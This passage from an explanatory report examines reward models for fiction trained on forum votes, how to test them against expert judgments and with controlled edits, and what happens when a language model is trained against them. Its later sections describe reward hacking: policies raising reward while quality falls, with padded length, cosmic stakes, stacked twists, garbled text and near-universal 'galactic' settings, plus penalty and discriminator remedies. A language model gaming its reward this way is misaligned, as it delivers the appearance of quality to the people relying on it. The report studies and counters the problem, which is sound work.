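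To explain the model's scores, Chen and colleagues identified ten aspects of stories that readers comment on. They sorted readers' comments into groups by vocabulary and named each group by hand. Paid raters then chose three to five of these aspects for each story, rated each from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings.

| Aspect | Comments | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 5,610 | 2.13 |
| Characters | 5,101 | 2.21 |
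| Scene description | 4,168 | 2.18 |
| Middle, twist, flow or conflict | 3,967 | 2.24 |
| Opening | 3,615 | 2.53 |
| Novelty | 2,782 | 2.49 |
| Funny | 1,153 | 3.25 |
| Horror | 815 | 2.49 |
| Sad | 462 | 3.12 |
| Heartwarming | 426 | 2.99 |

Raters rarely chose humor but gave it the highest ratings, probably because people mention humor mainly when it works. Twists were grouped with flow and conflict, so they have no separate rating. All ten aspects were related to upvotes, and none stood out.

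The model's scores for other kinds of writing are more revealing, as these averages show.

| Stories | Average score |
|---|---|
| Popular forum stories | 0.692 |
| Unpopular forum stories | 0.347 |
| Children's books | 0.318 |
| BookCorpus, a collection of books | 0.285 |
| Fairy tales | 0.233 |

The model scored books and fairy tales below forum stories that hardly anyone had upvoted. Chen and colleagues suspect the difference in writing style skewed the scores. They also warn against comparing the scores of unrelated stories. Either problem could explain the low scores, and either would make the model unreliable for judging fiction in general.

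It did better on another Reddit forum, r/shortscarystories. Its scores there correlated with paid readers' ratings at 0.578, about the same as on r/WritingPrompts (0.583). The raters judged the stories themselves, so the model must have learned something about readers' tastes as well as about visibility. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues kept the stories on which raters agreed most.

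### Tests against expert judgments

A reward model that has learned about craft should also predict the preferences of people who judge writing carefully. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this, WritingPreferenceBench, made up of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. Trained annotators rated the texts for creativity and style, and the researchers removed texts with serious errors. The genres include fiction, poetry and humor, but also advertisements and product manuals.

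Four reward models that give each text a single number averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. Fourteen untrained language models averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons before choosing, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It did better on English fiction (89.6%) than on English humor (72.9%).

The last result seems to conflict with LitBench, where reasoning lowered accuracy. But only one of the three reasoning models did this well, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Annotators working from a rubric may also choose texts for reasons that are easier to write down than those behind Reddit votes.

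A preference for length might also explain part of the 81.8%. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. The researchers don't report how often the longer text won.

Some of the other figures also need care. Two of the four single-number models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Ying and colleagues stress that some models' accuracy varies from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both extremes come from Chinese poetry. Nearly all the results in that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which implies that it has only about 11 pairs, so large swings are unsurprising.

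In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on expert judgments instead of votes, starting with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labeled by professional screenwriters. The model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of new pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 78% for LitBench's model, because the two tests used different pairs and different judges.

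*StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing reward models on human preferences between stories and found that the models often favored AI-written stories over human-written ones. Both stories in a LitBench pair come from the forum, so accuracy on LitBench can't reveal this bias.

None of these three projects reports how a model trained only on forum votes performs on its test. A useful experiment would be to run LitBench's reward model on the screenwriters' pairs. If, after controlling for length, it agreed with the screenwriters nearly as often as their own model does, votes and professional judgment would seem to have a lot in common.

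### Checking pairs in which the feature loses

A more direct test of whether a reward model relies on jokes is to look at pairs in which the funny story lost. The table shows results for three invented reward models on 1,000 pairs that each contain exactly one funny story. The funny story won in 600 of those pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the funny story won | Accuracy when it lost | Overall |
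|---|---|---|---|
| No reliance on jokes | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Some reliance | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Heavy reliance | 98% | 48% | 78% |

All three have the same overall accuracy, and the difference shows only in the separate figures. Researchers could calculate separate figures for length, twists or second-person narration once they had labeled the stories. They already have the labels for length, but Fein and colleagues don't report separate results for longer and shorter winners.

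A gap between the two figures doesn't prove that the model responds to humor, because funny winners may also have better characters or smoother prose. A model could then judge these pairs more accurately without using the jokes. To rule this out, researchers need to change only the joke in a story.

### Editing one feature at a time

In an editing test, a reward model scores a story before and after a single change. If the change raises the reward by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the edited version a 62% chance of being preferred.

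To test whether a reward model favors length, researchers could pad a 500-word story to 700 words by restating what the reader already knows. If the reward rises, the model probably favors length itself. They could also add 200 words of character development to the original story. If this raises the reward but padding doesn't, that would suggest the model favors what the extra words contribute to the story.

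To test how a reward model treats humor, researchers could add the same joke to stories where it fits and stories where it doesn't, such as one in which a doctor tells a family that someone has died. The model and human readers would both rate each story with and without the joke. If the reward rises even where readers think the joke ruins the scene, the model has learned to favor jokes with little regard for how well they work.

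Twists are the most interesting case because one word can remove them. In the story about the woman who brings an old man his tea, she writes "daughter" in the visitors' book. Changing this to "volunteer" leaves the story the same length but takes away the twist. A second edit can take away the preparation, by having the old man ask about the weather instead of his daughter. Here are invented rewards for the four versions:

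| What the old man asks about | She writes "daughter" | She writes "volunteer" |
|---|---|---|
| His daughter | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| The weather | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The twist adds 1.0 to the prepared story's score but only 0.5 to the unprepared one's, so this model would be rewarding preparation as well as surprise. If the twist added 1.0 in both rows, the model would be rewarding it as a surface feature, regardless of preparation.

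Removing the twist from the prepared story can't show this by itself. Without "daughter," the nightly news has no payoff, so a reader who cared only about craft would also rate the story lower. Most edits have a similar problem because it's almost impossible to change only one feature. Padding slows the pace, and a joke changes the tone of the sentences around it.

A language model that adds a joke to a story may also rewrite nearby sentences in its own style, and the reward may change because of the style rather than the joke. One remedy is to save the version with the joke, then have the language model remove the joke. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing either with the original, since both contain the language model's wording.

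*HARVE* (2026) describes a test of roughly this kind, with 1,203 pairs of answers to professional and general questions. In each pair, one answer has a single deliberate fault, such as a false claim of authority, but matches the other in length, structure and tone. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of how a reward model trained on story votes scores jokes, twists or length.

Chen and colleagues tested StoryER on stories that had been altered by programs to make them incoherent, and judged that it failed to recognize the incoherence. On a separate set of machine-written stories, its scores correlated at only 0.194 with people's ratings of coherence. Popular and unpopular forum stories are both mostly coherent, so the votes provided little training signal for telling coherent stories from incoherent ones.

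Adding damaged stories to the training data raised this correlation to 0.747 but lowered accuracy on the votes from 73.93% to 70.39%. A developer who wants a reward model that favors good stories may have to accept slightly less accurate vote predictions.

### Swapping the writing prompt

Researchers can test whether a reward model's score depends on prompt fit by keeping the story the same and changing the writing prompt. StoryER takes only the story as input, so the prompt can't affect its score.

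For a model that reads both, a single swap can mislead. A story about a genie might get a lower reward under the prompt about the devil's bargain because it no longer fits, or because the model gives less credit to every story under that prompt. Scoring two stories under both prompts solves the problem, as in this invented example:

| Story | Under the genie prompt | Under the devil prompt |
|---|---|---|
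| Genie story | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Devil story | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The matched rewards add up to 2.1 + 1.4 = 3.5, and the mismatched ones to 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. Each sum includes both prompts and both stories once, so any general credit for a prompt or a story cancels out when one sum is subtracted from the other. The difference is 1.4, so fit adds an average of 0.7 to a story's reward, which corresponds to a 67% chance that the model prefers the matched version.

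A model could pass this test just by matching the word "genie" in the prompt and the story. A harder version would swap in a prompt about a genie who understands every wish perfectly. The story about misunderstood wishes would still share most of the prompt's vocabulary but no longer fit its premise. *HARVE* includes pairs like this, in which one answer responds to a related but different prompt. No one seems to have tried either version on LitBench's reward models.

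## What happens to stories written to please such a reward model

On a test set, a reward model ranks stories that people have already written. When it is used to train a language model, it scores the stories that model writes, and training adjusts the model to raise those scores. When Baldo and colleagues trained a language model against LitBench's reward model in October 2026, the rewards kept rising, but the stories got worse on an outside benchmark, and by the end almost all of them contained the word "galactic."

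### Why training exposes faults that a test can miss

Suppose LitBench's reward model, despite its 78% accuracy, overrates any story with a galactic empire. If only 1 test pair in 200 contains such a story, the fault can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and nobody would notice.

The same fault can spread during training. Baldo and colleagues used a common method in which the policy (the language model being trained) writes several stories for each prompt. Training makes the stories with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If four stories get rewards of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.9, the average is 2.3 and only the last story is above it. If that story has a galactic empire, empires become slightly more common in the next batch.

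Small changes like this compound. Suppose 1 story in 1,000 has an empire at first, and each training step raises those odds by 5%. After 200 steps, the odds are about 17,000 times as high, and roughly 95% of stories have an empire.

Raising the reward without improving the text is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which quality improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. They argue that heavy training pushes a policy toward kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that surface features therefore dominate the scores for such text.

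LitBench's reward model seems vulnerable to this because it learned from stories written by people, while a policy's stories are all machine-written. Fein and colleagues tested it on five sets of writing comparisons that consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. Its accuracy was 47% to 54% on four of them, close to guessing, and 67% on the fifth.

The reward model also scores one story at a time, so its scores can't reflect repetition across stories. A single story about a galactic war may be good, and readers would object only after seeing the same war in reply to every prompt.

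### 200 steps of training on LitBench's reward model

Baldo and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already been through general training. They drew writing prompts from LitBench's training set, which has 12,414 different ones. At each step, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or 512 stories. Over 200 steps, it wrote 102,400 stories, covering at most about half of the prompts.

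To check whether the stories were really improving, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark with 32 writing prompts of its own. The policy wrote three stories for each prompt. A language model, GLM 5.2, rated all 96 stories on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults, and the benchmark converted the ratings to a score out of 100.

The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by step 200, while the reward kept climbing. Some of this drop could be noise, because the peak is the best of several measurements and probably includes some luck. The average over the last 50 steps, which is steadier, was 56.0, still 2.9 points below the peak.

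The most striking change was in subject matter. When Baldo and colleagues gave the policy 971 writing prompts it hadn't trained on, almost all of its final stories contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt was about.

They don't explain why this theme won. The popularity of space premises probably isn't the reason, because both stories in a LitBench pair answer the same prompt and benefit equally from its premise. It's more likely that few people on the forum write space stories for unrelated prompts, so the reward model would have seen hardly any pairs in which such a story lost.

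The policy also wrote out reasoning before each story, and the share of these passages that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model never received this reasoning, but when a story earns a high reward, training makes both the story and the reasoning before it more likely. Mentioning the forum may have helped the policy write stories that the reward model scored highly, or the name may have become more common only because it happened to appear before such stories.

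### Fifteen flaws in high-reward stories

In a second run, Baldo and colleagues had GLM 5.2 look for flaws that the reward model seemed to reward, so that they could penalize those flaws. GLM 5.2 described 15 of them. The table groups them by the features this report has covered and gives the training step at which each was added to the list.

| Feature | Flaw (training step) |
|---|---|
| Length | Runs well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues (25, then again at 45) |
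| | Repeats the same kind of confrontation with new villains (30) |
| | Adds a sentimental epilogue after the natural ending (50) |
| Prompt fit | Raises the stakes to a cosmic scale that the prompt doesn't call for (40) |
| | Repeats a line from the prompt as a refrain (90) |
| | Leaves the premise behind to tell the history of a movement or institution (100) |
| Twists | Reveals that a guilty act was secretly heroic (135) |
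| | Stacks one revelation on top of another (180) |
| Other | Circular dialogue that only sounds deep (10) |
| | Garbled text (15) |
| | Characters who lecture each other on philosophy (55) |
| | A whole society that serves as a metaphor for one feeling (85) |
| | An opponent who changes sides within a single scene (95) |
| | Names that change partway through (110) |
| | System logs and official documents that interrupt the story (175) |

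The refrain is an easy way to fit the prompt, because the policy can use it on any prompt without working out what the premise needs. The cosmic stakes, however, pull the story away from its premise. In one example, a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that keeps a continent from being destroyed.

The twist about hidden heroism works as a twist because it changes the meaning of earlier scenes. GLM 5.2's critique was that someone arrives to explain the hidden truth and the moral dilemma disappears. For example, the woman in the tea story might have always felt guilty about moving her father into a home, until a doctor tells her that his old house burned down the night he left. A writer could add a revelation like this to almost any story about guilt, much like the asylum ending.

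Further revelations can spoil even a good twist. The entry in the visitors' book would have much less effect if a nurse then explained that the old man had recognized his daughter all along, that he had pretended not to in order to protect her, and that he was protecting her from the nurse.

Some of the flaws seem to go against voters' tastes. Fein and colleagues broke the differences between LitBench's paired stories into 32 features and predicted the winners from them with 61.2% accuracy. Long passages of lore, dialogue used mainly for exposition, and sudden shifts from despair to hope all counted against a story. Yet the high-reward stories had characters who lectured and opponents who converted on the spot. If those descriptions are right, the reward model wasn't simply reproducing voters' tastes. The sentimental epilogues fit the votes better, because emotional self-reflection by the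 main character counted in a story's favor.

Some stories had stray Chinese characters or malformed words in the middle of English sentences. This garbled text is the clearest sign that the reward model was scoring writing it had not learned to judge. People on the forum rarely write like that, so the model would have had few votes on such text to learn from.

### Why did length come back?

Fein and colleagues had balanced LitBench for length, but according to GLM 5.2's report at step 25, stories of well over 2,000 words were getting higher rewards than more focused stories for the same prompt. The penalty list then covered only circular dialogue and garbled text, so penalties probably didn't cause the extra length.

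There are at least three possible explanations, and Baldo and colleagues didn't test any of them.

**The stories were longer than anything in the training data.** LitBench has no stories much longer than 1,500 words, so the balancing doesn't teach the reward model how to score one of 2,500. If the model learned to reward a sign of a fuller story, such as a second scene, it may keep raising the score well after readers would lose patience.

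The balance held only across all stories together. In the earlier example, length helped horror stories and hurt comic ones. A policy could turn most prompts into the kind of story that scores higher when it is longer, and galactic epics are plausibly of that kind. But this explanation would predict short comic stories just as well, so something else must have favored the epics.

**Longer stories contain more of what the reward model scores highly.** In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues study language models as judges. They split a text's chance of winning into the amount of information it contains, which depends on length, and qualities that don't, such as correctness and consistency. If each emotional moment or revelation adds a little to a story's reward, a story with six will beat a story with two. We would then expect to see repeated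 confrontations, extra epilogues and stacked revelations.

Work on other reward models supports some caution about balancing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five reward models chose a correct math answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). Length affected all five. An older model favored padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, scored correct answers lower for being long. The researchers also warn that a length correction based on figures pooled across prompts may fail when a model has to choose among answers to one prompt, which is the kind of choice a policy in training faces at every step.

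Edited stories could help separate the three explanations. Researchers could pad a 1,000-word story and a 2,500-word story with 300 words each that restate what readers already know. If padding raises the reward only for the longer story, the limit of the training data is probably the cause. If padding raises it only in certain genres, the overall balance is the better explanation. If padding has no effect but a new revelation raises the reward, the reward model is probably adding up the moments it scores highly.

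The stories could also be long because the policy already tended to write at length. Many language models do so without being rewarded for it, so the comparison needs the average story length before training.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a penalty for each known flaw:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (h₁(x, y) + h₂(x, y) + …)

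Here x is the writing prompt, y is the story and r is the reward model's score. Each h is 1 if the story has that flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ was 0.5, so a story with a reward of 12 and three flaws ends up with 10.5. A story with a reward of 11 and no flaws would now beat it.

The list of flaws changes as the policy does:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their rewards and whether each story scored above or below the average for its prompt.
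2. It describes flaws that appear in the above-average stories. A flaw needs examples from at least two prompts.
3. A second check throws out any flaw that the list already covers, and at most one new flaw is added.
4. A smaller language model checks every new story for all the flaws on the list.
5. A flaw comes off the list once none of the sampled stories show it.

The length penalty is an example of why the list has to keep changing. It entered the list at step 25 and returned at step 45, redefined to cover stories over 2,500 words. The policy had apparently stopped triggering the first version for a while, then started writing very long stories again.

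The penalized policy did better on the benchmark throughout the comparison:

| Measure | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The reward model scores the first policy's stories higher, although the benchmark rates them lower. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.26 means that the reward model would choose a typical story from the first policy about 78% of the time.

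The penalties slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the score still fell 1.6 points from its peak. One reason may be that a flaw still gives a net gain if it adds more than 0.5 to the reward. Another may be that GLM 5.2 can only describe a flaw after it has begun to spread.

### How much the flaw list and the scores can show

Length inflation was the first example in GLM 5.2's instructions of what to look for, so the fact that GLM 5.2 reported it is weaker evidence than if it had done so unprompted. The refrain and the hidden heroism weren't among the examples, which makes those findings somewhat more convincing.

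GLM 5.2 also had instructions to list only flaws and leave out anything good that the reward model favored, so a well-made joke or a carefully prepared twist could not have made the list. In Fein and colleagues' analysis of the votes, witty or darkly humorous dialogue counted in a story's favor, so the reward model may well have favored it too. At most, the list suggests that forced jokes weren't an obvious problem.

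The list also doesn't show that any flaw caused a high reward. Long stories may have scored well because of their vivid scenes, and their epilogues may have added nothing. The flaws come from the run with penalties, so some of the later ones may be ways around earlier penalties. That is less likely to be the general explanation, because in the same researchers' counseling experiment, a policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed flaws per reply, compared with fewer than two for the penalized policy.

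A bigger problem for the comparison is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. The penalties steered the policy away from whatever GLM 5.2 judged to be a flaw, which should raise its scores from GLM 5.2 even if other readers saw no improvement. For the counseling task, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings also showed that the penalties helped. They didn't repeat this check for stories.

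The shared role can't explain why the first policy got worse, because that run had no penalties. But the evidence for the decline is one judge's ratings in one run, with no human readers. The spread of "galactic" is firmer evidence of a problem because anyone can check it by counting the word.

### Training with human stories and a judge

Forum votes can also guide training without a reward model that predicts them. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) selected 25,000 high-scoring r/WritingPrompts stories and trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to imitate them. They then trained it further with two other models.

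One was a judge, which compared each new story with a human story for the same prompt and picked the better one. The other was a discriminator, which estimated the probability that a person had written the new story. The reward was that probability if the new story won the comparison and zero if it lost. To earn a high reward, a story therefore had to beat the human story and resemble what people write.

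The discriminator kept learning as the policy changed, which gave it a way to discourage repetition. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy with the judge alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. An ideal discriminator would estimate the probability that a story with some feature is human as

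D = human share / (human share + policy's share)

If it looked only at tone, and half of the policy's stories were ominous, an ominous story would get 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17. Any other story would get 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or about 0.64. The ominous tone would reduce a winning story's reward by almost three-quarters, and the penalty would shrink as the tone became less common.

When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on length to distinguish human-written stories from the policy's, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter in response. Damani and colleagues fixed this by instead giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

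They also told the judge not to prefer a story merely because it was shorter, which suggests they worried about a bias toward brevity. They reminded a different judge, used only for the final evaluation, that longer isn't necessarily better. The policy could write at most 2,048 tokens, so it couldn't produce the 2,500-word stories that GLM 5.2 criticized.

Training with both the judge and the discriminator raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training with the judge alone raised the win rate slightly more, but the stories were less varied and less humanlike. A more common safeguard penalizes the policy for drifting from its earlier word choices. Even at its strongest setting, this penalty produced less humanlike stories than the discriminator did.

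Neither win rate comes from human readers, and human-written stories still won 78% of the comparisons. One sample shows both the improvement and a remaining weakness. In the prompt, elves and dwarves were granted a portal to this realm, while humans made their own. The judge-only policy wrote about a thunderous river of humanity and ended with a string of one-line pronouncements. The policy with the discriminator wrote about a farmer who repairs his missing brother's pack and finds that it is a gateway. This story is much more ordinary, though it makes little sense that the farmer gathers driftwood for his tools from a trench in a field.

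The 22% can't be compared with Baldo and colleagues' 60.5, because the policies, judges and measures all differ. A fairer test would add a discriminator to training on LitBench's reward model. If 95% of the policy's stories and 1% of people's stories had a galactic setting, the formula would give such a story a probability of about 0.01. Multiplying the reward by that number would remove nearly all the benefit of writing about the galaxy, as long as the short descriptions mentioned the setting. (LitBench's rewards can be negative, so researchers would first have to convert them to a positive scale.)
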